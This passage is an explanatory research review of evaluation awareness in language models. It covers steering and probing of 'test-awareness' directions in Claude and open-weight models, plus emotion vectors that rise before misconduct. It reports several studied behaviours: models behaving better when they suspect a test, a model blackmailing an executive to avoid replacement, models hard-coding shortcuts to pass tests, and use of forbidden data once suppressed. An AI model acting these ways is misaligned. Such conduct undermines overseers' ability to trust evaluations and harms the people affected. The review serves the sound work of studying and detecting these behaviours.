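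The researchers then suppressed the same kinds of vectors during longer conversations with the automated auditor. They used 50 of the auditor's scenarios and a lower steering strength, because the original strength degraded the model's responses. For several vectors, suppression reduced remarks about testing and increased behaviour that the auditor flagged as concerning. The strongest effects were significantly larger than those of random features. Suppressing either the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the vector contrasting fictional and real scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. No setting made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

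In one of these conversations, the model had to train a content filter and would gain from using private data marked "do not use". Normally it left the data out, citing the warning and the users' privacy. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. In another, it managed a mining operation that was poisoning villages downstream. Normally it wrote that this was a test and refused to take part, but with the feature suppressed, it treated the poisoning as an acceptable consequence of production. In general, the steered model went along with harmful instructions or with situations that invited misconduct, but did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

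Suppressing evaluation awareness affected an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 more than the final model. Without steering, the snapshot remarked on the tests less often than the final model and took misaligned actions slightly more often. Steering with almost any of the vectors reduced its remarks to zero, and its rate of misaligned actions rose more than the final model's, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the synthetic honeypots. Anthropic inferred that later training had improved the model in ways that don't depend on evaluation awareness.

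That is a reasonable inference, but the steering also seems to have removed more of the earlier snapshot's awareness. Any awareness that remained in the final model could have kept its behaviour good. Hua makes a related point about similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, and recommends steering at several layers until the remarks disappear. To compare the two snapshots fairly, researchers would need to steer both until they made equally few remarks, and then count the misaligned actions.

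### Natural variation in the features

Suppressing the features doesn't by itself show whether their natural activity matters, so Anthropic's team also tested whether that activity predicted behaviour in unsteered runs. They needed some runs in which the model misbehaved and some in which it behaved well without mentioning a test. The final model mentioned the test so often that too few other runs remained for a reliable analysis, and it had taken no misaligned actions on the 100 synthetic honeypots. The team therefore used the earlier snapshot from their comparison of features.

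The researchers sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts and sorted the 1,000 runs into three groups: misaligned actions, good behaviour with a remark about testing, and good behaviour without one. Hardly any runs combined a misaligned action with such a remark. For each run, the researchers then averaged the activation of each of the four features in the first table over the prompt and response, and used these averages as scores, both individually and added together.

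The features were modestly good at distinguishing runs in which the model remarked on being tested from runs in which it didn't. Among runs without such a remark, they predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but Anthropic called the performance "quite weak" and noted that the features leave most of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

Even this weak result may overstate what the features contribute, because the reading includes the model's response. The team pointed out that the features could be responding to a remark about testing that the model has already made. The same problem can affect the prediction of misaligned actions. A model that declines to falsify records will often write about fraud, and a feature that promotes the word "fraud" may well respond to that text. The reading would then be higher in runs where the model behaves well, even if the feature had not influenced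 the decision.

The team repeated the analysis on the prompts alone, which removed this problem. The features still predicted both remarks and misaligned actions, but more weakly. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the features help determine whether the model mentions a test.

However, a reading from the prompt is the same for all ten runs of that prompt, so the prompt-only result reflects only differences between scenarios. Scenarios that look more artificial may also describe more blatant misconduct, which would give the model another reason to behave well. To separate these explanations, researchers could write more and less realistic versions of the same scenario, keeping the temptation constant, and check whether the feature and the behaviour changed together.

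On the other hand, a reading that is the same for all ten runs can't score very high. Suppose that 50 of the 100 prompts each lead to one misaligned run in ten, and the other 50 prompts never do. There are then 50 misaligned runs and 950 good ones. Suppose too that a feature is always higher on the safe prompts, so that a low reading perfectly identifies the risky ones. Each misaligned run is correctly ranked against the 500 good runs from safe prompts but ties with the 450 good runs from risky prompts. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

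(500 + 225) / 950 = 0.76

So even a perfect indicator of risky scenarios would have a moderate AUC in this example. A weak prompt-only result limits how much the features can explain, but it would limit this more if the readings differed from run to run.

### How much of the improvement the features explain

Anthropic found that the "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active on honeypots during training, and that suppressing it increased misaligned behaviour. The company concluded that the feature's increased activity was likely partly responsible for the decline in misaligned behaviour on such tests.

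The argument is sound about direction, provided that the steering worked through the feature's normal role. To find out how much the feature contributed, one would also need the size of each change:

change in misbehaviour ≈ k × a

Here a is how far the feature rose during training, and k is the change in misbehaviour for each unit of that rise. For example, if suppression lowers the feature by 20 units and raises misbehaviour by 8 percentage points, and the effect is proportional, then k is −0.4 points per unit. A rise of 2 units during training would then account for a fall in misbehaviour of only 0.8 points, while a rise of 20 units would account for a fall of 8 points. A more direct experiment would lower the feature in the final model by exactly the amount that training had raised it. The published tests used a strength chosen to produce visible effects, so they can't show how much the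 feature's rise during training reduced misbehaviour.

If suppression restores the behaviour of a model that doesn't suspect a test, comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4 give a rough idea of how much awareness could matter. On the synthetic honeypots, awareness would explain most of the improvement over Claude Sonnet 4, since the highest misbehaviour rate with steering was 8 to 9 percent, compared with about 11 percent for the older model. It would explain only a few points of the more than 40-point improvement in the research-sabotage tests, and none of the improvement in the financial-crimes tests.

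The results from runs without steering are compatible with the features making a real but small contribution to good behaviour. Behaviour tended to be better when the features were more active, as one would expect from the steering results. But a developer couldn't use the features to predict reliably which runs would go wrong, and steering doesn't measure how much of the natural variation the features cause. The team may also have missed a stronger relationship because they averaged each feature over all tokens. A brief burst of activity at the moment of decision would barely change the average over a long scenario full of emails.

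Other evidence also suggests that awareness can't explain the whole improvement. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger thezvi argues that the model also improved in situations that could occur identically in real use, so it could not know it was being tested. Single harmful requests are a possible example. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.29 percent of them, compared with 98.22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The older model had little room for improvement, though, and such requests are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it has tools and a motive to misuse them.

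### Other explanations for the steering results

The steering results might have nothing to do with evaluation awareness if the vectors also represented ethical behaviour. Anthropic gave the example of a vector that averages a direction for awareness and a direction for ethics. Suppressing it would make the model both less aware of being evaluated and less ethical, even if neither affects the other. The company could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the prompts used to make the contrastive vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the texts that activate the SAE features didn't suggest ethical concepts.

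That defence is not entirely convincing for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious". Many honeypots invite the model to commit or conceal fraud, so the feature might help the model recognise wrongdoing within the story as well as recognise that the story is made up. If so, suppressing it would make the model less alert to wrongdoing. The contrast between fictional and real scenarios is harder to explain this way because its two prompts differ by a single word. Steering with either vector increased several kinds of concerning behaviour in the auditor's conversations, so awareness that the scenario is artificial remains the more likely common factor.

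A feature's label also doesn't reliably predict what steering with it will do. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals. Evaluation awareness may therefore share internal structure with traits that seem largely unrelated to it, or be affected by them at later layers.

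Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. When the model deleted the incriminating files, it did not discuss whether to do so, which is unusual for misaligned runs without steering. Anthropic suggested that steering might have pushed the model to take every available action without much thought about ethics, or might have made it reason less well. The researchers excluded garbled responses, but a model can write fluently and still reason poorly. Two results are evidence against this explanation. Steering with random features at the same strength as the chosen SAE features caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots, and the model that used the forbidden data still understood that it was breaking a rule. Testing the steered model on ordinary reasoning tasks and plain questions about ethics would show more clearly whether its judgement had suffered.

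It is also unclear whether steering removed the model's awareness of being tested or only its tendency to mention it. One reply to Hua points out that a steered model might still recognise the test but be less willing to make controversial statements, or less aware of its own reasons. Hua expects spoken and unspoken awareness to fall together, particularly when the vector comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the model mentioning the test. Anthropic suggested that some features may relate mainly to mentioning the test and others to recognising it, which could explain why every vector reduced the mentions but only some led to misaligned actions.

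The remark itself may also affect behaviour. Once a model has written that a scenario is a test of its honesty, it continues from that text, and an honest answer is the natural continuation. In the auditor's conversations, the settings with fewer remarks tended to have more concerning behaviour, though the pattern was noisy. Anthropic noted that a hidden awareness could produce both the remarks and the good behaviour, or the remarks could produce the good behaviour. The agent that deleted the files is evidence for hidden awareness, since its original response had not mentioned a test, but it is a single case.

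If awareness does improve behaviour, the model need not be trying to deceive its testers. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. It found no features for deception or secrecy when it compared snapshots of the model, though it acknowledged that this is not conclusive. The steered model's mistakes also fit this explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 mostly became more compliant, whereas a model hiding harmful goals might have started to pursue them once it believed the situation was real. Even so, a model that needs the reminder will behave worse in real use than in tests. Suppressing similar vectors in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, had little effect on its rate of misaligned behaviour, and Hua suggests that changes in training may have made the model less dependent on such reminders.

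## Did later studies of evaluation awareness find the same agreement?

Later studies mostly found less agreement between monitoring and steering than Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that model, suppressing evaluation-awareness features led to some misbehaviour, and the features' natural activity weakly predicted misbehaviour. Most of the new evidence concerns one direction, built from pairs of short prompts that describe either a test or real use. Steering along this direction can strongly change how often open-weight models signal or mention that they suspect they are being tested, but projections onto it are of little use for predicting which prompts will make them do so. In Claude Opus 4.5, suppressing similar vectors reduced remarks about testing but had little effect on how the model behaved. Anthropic's account of that experiment includes no monitoring results for comparison.

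### A model that marks suspected tests

A model's spontaneous remarks about being tested are becoming a poor measure of whether it recognises tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

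To check whether a direction detects unspoken awareness of being tested, researchers need to know for each response whether the model thought it was in a test. Asking the model does not show whether it suspected a test before being asked. Sorting prompts by source doesn't work either, because people try jailbreaks in ordinary chats, and a model may treat a benchmark question as a normal request.

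Donnelly and colleagues got that label by training Qwen3.5-27B to write a section sign (§). Their model is a "model organism", a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose "X100" models add the sign to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. A system prompt then told the model that it was an X100.

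Qwen learned the habit, but its reasoning also contained long discussions of it, so anyone could have found the answer by reading the text. The team collected responses in which Qwen had used the sign on a benchmark question or omitted it when answering a real user. Another model deleted the discussion of tests and of the sign, and the team trained Qwen on the edited responses. Afterwards, only 0.5 percent of Qwen's reasoning traces mentioned the sign. They also almost never mentioned that the user might be testing it, although on some knowledge benchmarks up to 20 percent still mentioned that the question looked like a test item.

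There is good evidence that the sign is related to evaluation. When told in the system prompt that nobody was evaluating it, the model used the sign in less than 1 percent of responses on every benchmark. When told that an evaluation was under way, its rate on HarmBench, the set of harmful requests, rose from 5.0 to 94.3 percent.

Without such a statement, however, the sign appears mainly in answers to exam-like questions. It appeared in 99.7 percent of answers on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but in 0.2 percent of responses to scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. The team also compared the sign with what the original Qwen wrote about the same prompts. The sign was more common where the original had written that a question looked like a test item (a rank correlation of 0.42), and slightly less common where it had written that the user might be testing its behaviour (−0.09).

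The second kind of suspicion matters more for safety testing and is closer to what Sonnet 4.5 expressed in honeypot scenarios. The training data may have contributed to the imbalance, because every example with the sign came from a benchmark. A direction that fails to predict the sign might therefore still predict suspicion in a honeypot, or the reverse.

### TH-16 steers the sign without predicting it

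Donnelly and colleagues tested ten directions. One, which they call TH-16, is the difference in means over sixteen pairs of prompts that Tim Hua and colleagues wrote for an earlier steering study. One pair contrasts "You are currently being deployed" with "You are currently being tested". Donnelly's team computed TH-16 in the original Qwen, which had never learned about the sign, and then used it for both monitoring and steering in the trained model, with the same system prompt and benchmarks.

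The table shows results on four sets of prompts. WildChat contains real users' messages, and BBH contains reasoning tasks. The other two contain harmful requests with added hints that they might be part of a test. The AUC is for a reading taken just before the model starts to reason.

| Prompts | AUC for predicting the sign | Sign rate, no steering | Steered towards "test" | Steered towards "real use" |
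|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| BBH | 0.931 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |

The median AUC is 0.485, no better than guessing. TH-16 predicts the sign well only on BBH, which is also the only set where steering towards "test" had no effect. On the other three sets, steering had large effects in both directions, but the natural projection did not help predict the sign.

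The good result on BBH probably has little to do with awareness, since the prompt's first word ("Answer" or "Make") predicts the sign even better than TH-16 does. At the first token, the model has processed only that word and the system prompt, so there are just two possible activations. Any direction along which they differ will separate them, so its AUC will be close to the first word's own 0.973 or, if it points the other way, about 0.03. In the published results, one probe scored 0.979 at the first token and another kind of readout scored 0.022.

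TH-16's score of 0.931 comes from the end of the prompt, where the activation can reflect the whole prompt. But any consistent difference between the "Answer" and "Make" tasks could produce that score. At the start of the reasoning, where the team used a different layer, TH-16 scored only 0.427 on the same benchmark. A fairer test would compare only BBH prompts that start with the same word, as the better refusal studies compared harmful requests only with other harmful requests.

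The failure on WildChat is more informative because another direction reached an AUC of 0.794 there. The team built that direction from sentences in which the original Qwen had voiced awareness of being tested. Although it predicted better than TH-16, it was less effective for steering. On a separate set of WildChat prompts, it raised the sign rate from 4.4 percent to 12.9 percent, while TH-16 at the same strength raised it to 23.6 percent. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar division between prediction and steering for truthfulness and sentiment.

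Even the better predictor was unreliable across benchmarks. Its median AUC of 0.661 was the highest of the ten directions at that position, but Donnelly and colleagues also tested twelve neutral directions, and it fell below the 95th percentile of their scores, 0.692. The Jacobian Lens, a method that translates activations into the words they make more likely, had a median of 0.717, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of 22 versions.

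Part of the failure may lie in the label. The team sampled answers to 200 EvalAwareBench prompts eight times, and the overall sign rate varied with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points around a mean of 11.9 percent. Suppose every prompt had the same 11.9 percent chance of producing the sign. The expected standard deviation would be

√(0.119 × 0.881 / 200) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points, which is close to the observed figure. On this benchmark, then, whether the sign appears may depend largely on chance in sampling, and no reading from before the response can predict that. On BBH, the same calculation gives 3.4 points, while the observed value was 1.1, so most prompts there must give the same result nearly every time. Eight samples allow only a rough estimate, and the test did not include WildChat, where the success of other readouts suggests that the label is more predictable.

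Building the directions from the original model prevents a probe from learning whatever happens to predict the sign, which would make the test too easy. But training may have changed how the model represents evaluation, leaving the old direction slightly wrong. This probably doesn't fully explain TH-16, because the old direction still steered the trained model well. Steering may tolerate such a change better than monitoring does, though, since it can work even when the direction is only roughly right.

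The team also read TH-16 and steered with it at different layers, and every layer has its own version of the direction. The readings in the table come from layer 14. Steering towards "test" used six layers between 8 and 28, and steering towards "real use" used six between 20 and 40. Neither set included layer 14, so the team never added the exact vector it had read.

In their steering experiments, Donnelly and colleagues compared TH-16 with other evaluation directions but not with random vectors. General disruption is still unlikely to explain the effect, since steering in opposite directions had opposite effects on the sign rate on three of the benchmarks. The chosen settings also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by only 3.6 points in one direction and 0.2 in the other. All these results come from a single trained model, so another base model or training method might give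 different results.

### The same prompt pairs in other models

Hua and colleagues had earlier used the sixteen pairs to steer a model organism they had trained. According to Donnelly and colleagues, that model added type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations but not in real use, and it treated any contact with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering towards "real use" reduced this behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues don't report whether the vector also predicted when the model would write type hints. Hua and colleagues had also trained the model to respond to its main cue, whereas the later Qwen model responds to features of the prompts themselves.

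Heidari and colleagues matched monitoring and steering more closely by using the same direction and the same 1,000 prompts for both. They studied four open-weight models, derived the direction from Hua's pairs, and took the prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. The direction separated MASK from ordinary chat but hardly tracked which responses mentioned a test. Steering with it nevertheless increased such mentions.

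The correlations, all below 0.19, sound negligible, but mentions were rare. For a yes-or-no outcome, this formula links the rank correlation ρ to the AUC:

ρ = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUC − 1)

In Qwen3-32B, 5.3 percent of responses had a score above zero, which is the share of positive cases, p. At that share, the highest correlation at any layer, 0.188, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74 if each response is counted separately. A monitor with that AUC would be moderately useful.

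Random directions did almost as well, however. Their highest correlation in the same model was 0.134, or an AUC of about 0.67. This baseline is hard to beat because Heidari and colleagues drew ten random directions for each layer and reported the maximum. The evaluation direction failed to beat it in most of the models, which doesn't prove that the direction contains no information about mentions. But anyone who searches dozens of layers for the best correlation will find a similar one by luck.

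Reading the activations at the last token of the response, after the model had written any remark about a test, still gave a correlation no higher than for random directions. A direction that represented the model's current belief about being tested should have had a higher correlation there.

The measure of awareness is uncertain too. The judge model, which scored responses from 0 to 3, was told to choose the lower score when in doubt. Heidari and colleagues then repeated the scoring on a scale from 0 to 100 with looser instructions. For fine-tuned versions of Olmo3, the share of responses scoring above zero rose from 3–6 percent to 57–67 percent. The looser judge mostly gave high scores to models reasoning about an assigned role, such as a press officer who must deny a scandal, so the stricter scores are more credible. The projection predicted neither set of scores better than random directions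 did.

The steering effect varied between models. Adding the direction at one layer raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, about 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular, and some settings produced empty responses. The random baselines apply only to the readings, so it is less clear how much of the steering effect is specific to this direction. Steering towards "real use" was also a weak check, because the unsteered models almost never mentioned a test.

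The direction also separates test prompts from chat less reliably than a best-layer AUC above 0.7 suggests. At several layers, particularly in the Olmo models, the AUC was below 0.5, so the direction ranked test prompts as more like real use than chat. In Nemotron3-49B, the direction separated the two sets at the last token only in the earliest layers. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, the middle layers separated MASK from chat, but in reverse, with an AUC of about 0.3. A developer who had set a threshold using the other two benchmarks in the study would have got the classification backwards on MASK.

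### Steering at one layer or several

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models and seem at first to have found the opposite mismatch, a signal that is easy to read but has little effect when steered. Difference-in-means directions separated evaluation-like from deployment-like questions with an AUC of up to 0.86, but steering at a single layer changed AUC by at most 0.017.

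The best reading is from layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the single-layer steering results are from Gemma2-9B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Because the models differ, these two figures don't show that any one vector can be read but not used for steering.

Unlike the readings in the marker study, these predict how a question was labelled. The questions come from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), whose creators labelled each one as evaluation-like or deployment-like. A high AUC means that the activations distinguish the two categories, not that they reveal whether the model recognised a test. The activations often contained this information even when the model failed to use it. After Nayan and colleagues reworded the questions, the accuracy of Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, but a probe trained on the original wording still separated the categories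 with an AUC of at least 0.98. That probe used logistic regression, which can pick up any difference between the categories, including their subject matter.

Steering at several layers had much clearer effects. Nayan and colleagues added the evaluation direction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15, and also tried random vectors, which reproduced none of the effects:

- The model became worse at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, with a drop in AUC of up to 0.123.
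- The success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench changed by 7.5 percentage points in either direction.
- On the SAD questions, a discrimination score rose from −0.05 to 0.945.

The last number shows that steering could control the model's answer. The model had not become better at the task, because the researchers add that, when steered, it labelled every deployment prompt as an evaluation.

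It would be premature to conclude that steering needs several layers to work. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the pushes accumulate. Ignoring how the layers in between respond, the activation after layer 15 is

h′ ≈ h + α(v₄ + v₉ + v₁₅)

where v₄, v₉ and v₁₅ are the directions for those layers. If they point roughly the same way, the total push is up to three times as large as a single one of the same strength. The multi-layer experiment also used another model. To isolate the effect of using several layers, researchers would have to keep the model and the total push the same.

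Heidari and colleagues found that steering a single layer was enough, and one of their models was also Qwen3-8B. But they counted spontaneous remarks about testing, while Nayan and colleagues measured how well the model distinguished tests from real use. Getting a model to talk about tests may be much easier than changing its judgement of whether it is being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem, whose results Nayan and colleagues cite, also measured what the model said. In the larger model QwQ-32B, steering raised the share of responses voicing awareness of being tested from 17.8 to 58.0 percent, or reduced it to 0.8 percent.

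On HarmBench, steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards "evaluation" made harmful requests more successful, and steering it towards "deployment" made them less successful. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they recognise a test. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, suppressing awareness of a test made some behaviour worse.

The direction also doesn't have the same effect as telling a model about an evaluation in words. When Nayan and colleagues added a statement that a grader would assess the response, compliance with harmful requests fell by an average of 4.8 percentage points across 35 models. A statement that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. This may be because the direction partly represents whether a situation is hypothetical. In a related Llama model, describing a task as hypothetical instead of real reduced outright refusals from 16.5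 to 10.7 percent.

Prompt format also complicates this result, as it did with the first word in BBH. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguished tests from real use in ordinary transcripts with an AUC of 0.644. On prompts that varied format and purpose independently, its AUC fell to 0.491 because it treated almost anything in benchmark format as an evaluation. The steering may therefore have affected how the model detects format as much as its awareness of being tested.

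Nayan and colleagues also checked whether models with a stronger internal signal were better at recognising tests, and found no statistically significant correlation (−0.11). Only one of the 15 correlations between six measures of evaluation awareness was significant. The models best at recognising tests were also the least affected by how a harmful request was framed, and this correlation held after the researchers adjusted for model size. A developer therefore can't infer from a good probe that a model will recognise tests, or that its behaviour will depend on whether it recognises them.

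### Suppressing awareness in Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic repeated its suppression experiments for the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025. It had not trained this model on the honeypot-like scenarios that it suspected had made Sonnet 4.5 more aware of tests. Remarks about testing were less common in an early snapshot of Opus 4.5, but by the end of training they had returned to about the level of Sonnet 4.5.

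One vector was averaged over a set of Hua's contrasting prompts, so it is closely related to TH-16. Others came from contrasting a simulated test with a conversation, or fiction with reality, and the rest were SAE features. Anthropic subtracted all these vectors at the middle layer, used random SAE features as a control, and ran a wider range of tests than before.

| Test | Suppressing awareness vectors | Suppressing random features |
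|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an automated auditor | Fewer remarks about testing, modestly more misbehaviour | Similar effects, but weaker |
| Research sabotage and framing for crimes | No change | No change |
| Blackmail | Slightly more misbehaviour with some vectors | No increase |
| Resisting instructions to deceive a user | Worse with several vectors, better with some | Sometimes as large an effect |
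| Sycophancy towards users with impossible beliefs | Worse with several vectors, better with some | Sometimes as large an effect |
| Biology knowledge | No significant change | Not a focus of the comparison |

The blackmail result is the clearest sign of a specific effect, though the effect is small. In the auditor's conversations, part of the increase in misbehaviour came from disturbing the model, and the increase was in mildly concerning behaviour that Opus 4.5 already showed without steering. On the deception test, the model typically failed to tell the user about the developer's instructions but did not give harmful advice. The model had rarely mentioned being tested during the deception and sycophancy tests, so there was less awareness to suppress.

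The biology test addressed another concern, that a model might hide dangerous knowledge when it suspects it is being evaluated. Neither the awareness vectors nor a set of refusal vectors significantly changed the model's scores. This is some evidence against deliberate underperformance, but only if the vectors affected whatever would cause it.

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness affects Opus 4.5's behaviour noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5's, but warned that the vectors and tests were not the same. As with Sonnet 4.5, steering may have stopped the model's remarks about being tested without removing the awareness. This possibility is worth testing because single-layer and multi-layer results differed in open-weight models, and especially since the auditor's conversations show that the vectors did reduce the remarks.

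The card's account of the suppression experiments does not report whether the same vectors predicted behaviour in unsteered runs. The nearest evidence comes from Qwen, where Donnelly and colleagues tested TH-16 and the pair that contrasts a simulated test with a conversation. Neither predicted the sign on real users' messages, and the second had a median AUC of 0.555 over the four benchmarks. Both could still steer the sign. These results are weak evidence of how the vectors would perform in Claude, a different model with different training.

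Anthropic also inferred that evaluation awareness is "less salient" to Opus 4.5. Because this claim concerns what happens in the model without steering, comparing how active the vectors are in unsteered runs of both models, on the same prompts, would test it more directly than suppression can.

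## Do internal signals that precede a model's misconduct also cause it?

Researchers have found internal signals that rise shortly before a model blackmails someone, cheats on a test or destroys a user's work. Steering some of these signals can change how often the misconduct happens. It is less clear how well they warn of it, because the best-known examples are selected transcripts with no comparison to runs in which the model behaved well. Anthropic made that comparison in Claude Mythos Preview, and the monitoring and steering results agreed. But the emotions that rose before destructive actions in that model were pleasant, whereas in the earlier examples it was desperation that rose.

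### Vectors for 171 emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and that depend on the model's internal representation of that emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

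They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences each emotion. With 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, this gave 1,200 stories per emotion. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then compared the emotions:

v_emotion = mean(h on stories about this emotion) − mean(h on stories about all the emotions)

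This is a difference in means taken against other emotions rather than neutral text, so whatever all emotional stories share cancels out. The vectors still picked up some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team found the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts and removed them from every vector. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

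In large collections of documents, the vectors were most active on passages that express the corresponding emotion. The "desperate" vector also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. In a stricter test, the researchers varied little more than the dose in a message from a user who says they have taken the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. The vectors therefore reflect what the dose means and not just emotional vocabulary.

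The emotion vectors follow whichever emotion matters to the current text, no matter whose it is. The team found no lasting activity that represents the Assistant's own emotional state. In prompts where the user's emotion should differ from the model's, readings at the last token before the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. A developer who wants to monitor the model would have to read the vectors on the model's own turns, because distressed users would otherwise trigger false alarms.

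The vectors' names may also overstate their likeness to human emotions. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, points out that human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike the consistent and discrete patterns in Claude. He adds that the vectors change the model's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. The steering results don't depend on whether he is right, but it is safest to treat "desperate" as a label for a direction built from stories about desperate people.

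### Preferences among tasks

Before turning to misconduct, Sofroniew and colleagues compared monitoring and steering using the model's preferences. They listed 64 activities, had the model choose between them in pairs, and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then measured how strongly each emotion vector activated as the model read about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

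Next, they steered the model while it read half of the activities but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the average score of the steered activities by 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. They tested 35 vectors in all. Vectors whose natural activity correlated more strongly with preference also shifted preference more when used for steering (correlation 0.85). Vetter and colleagues found no such relationship for the SAE features that rise in misaligned models.

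The 35 vectors don't amount to 35 independent tests, however, because emotion vectors have a lot in common. Their largest shared component runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and accounts for 26 percent of the variation among them. Suppose only this component, u, affects preference, and each emotion vector contains some amount a of it:

v_emotion = a u + (a part with no effect on preference)

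If a vector has a large a, its projection mostly reflects u, so it will correlate strongly with preference. Adding the vector also mostly adds u, so it will steer preference strongly. A single direction that both predicts and controls preference could therefore produce much of the 0.85. Monitoring and steering would still agree, but for pleasantness in general and not for each of the 35 emotions.

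### The "desperate" vector in blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, follows the "desperate" vector through two transcripts that end in misconduct. In the first, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The experiment used an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The released model rarely resorts to blackmail in this test.

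Without steering, the vector first became active on emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about the affair, where it reflected the executive's desperation. It became active again as the model wrote its own response, and it spiked where the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided to blackmail the executive. Activity returned to normal when the model went back to sending ordinary emails.

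The researchers tested whether the "desperate" vector contributes to blackmail by steering with it across a set of similar scenarios. The unsteered snapshot committed blackmail 22 percent of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced particularly extreme responses, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

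Other emotions had less predictable effects. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Counting only blackmail would show an improvement at high strength, although the executive would be no better off. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, possibly because the model hesitated less. Unpleasant emotions therefore don't all push the model towards misconduct.

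The second transcript comes from a coding test in which the model had to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passes the tests but fails on lists in general. The "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. In similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

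Subtracting "calm" and adding "desperate" increased cheating by about the same amount, but had different effects on the text. With less "calm", the text included outbursts in capital letters and questions about whether the model was supposed to cheat. With more "desperate", the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so someone monitoring the text for signs of stress would have missed those cases. This shows that steering along the "desperate" direction can change behaviour without producing emotional wording, but not how often the same thing happens without steering.

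### What two transcripts can't show

The steering results are good evidence that the "desperate" direction can influence blackmail and cheating. The evidence that its natural activity predicts them is much weaker, since it consists of one transcript for each behaviour, and both end in misconduct. The snapshot did not commit blackmail in 78 percent of its runs, which could be used for comparison, but Anthropic doesn't report in its summary whether the direction stayed less active in them.

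Suppose a model commits blackmail in 22 of 100 runs of a scenario, and the vector spikes in all 22. If it also spikes in 60 of the other 78 runs, only 22 of the 82 runs with spikes involve blackmail. That is 27 percent, barely above the 22 percent rate across all runs. If it spikes in only 10 of the others, the figure is 22 of 32, or 69 percent. The published transcript is consistent with either case.

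There are reasons to expect spikes in well-behaved runs too. The threat of replacement is part of the scenario whether or not the model responds with blackmail. In the coding test, every honest attempt fails, and repeated failure could raise the "desperate" vector and separately make cheating more attractive. A better test would check whether, after the same number of failures, the vector was higher in runs where the model went on to cheat.

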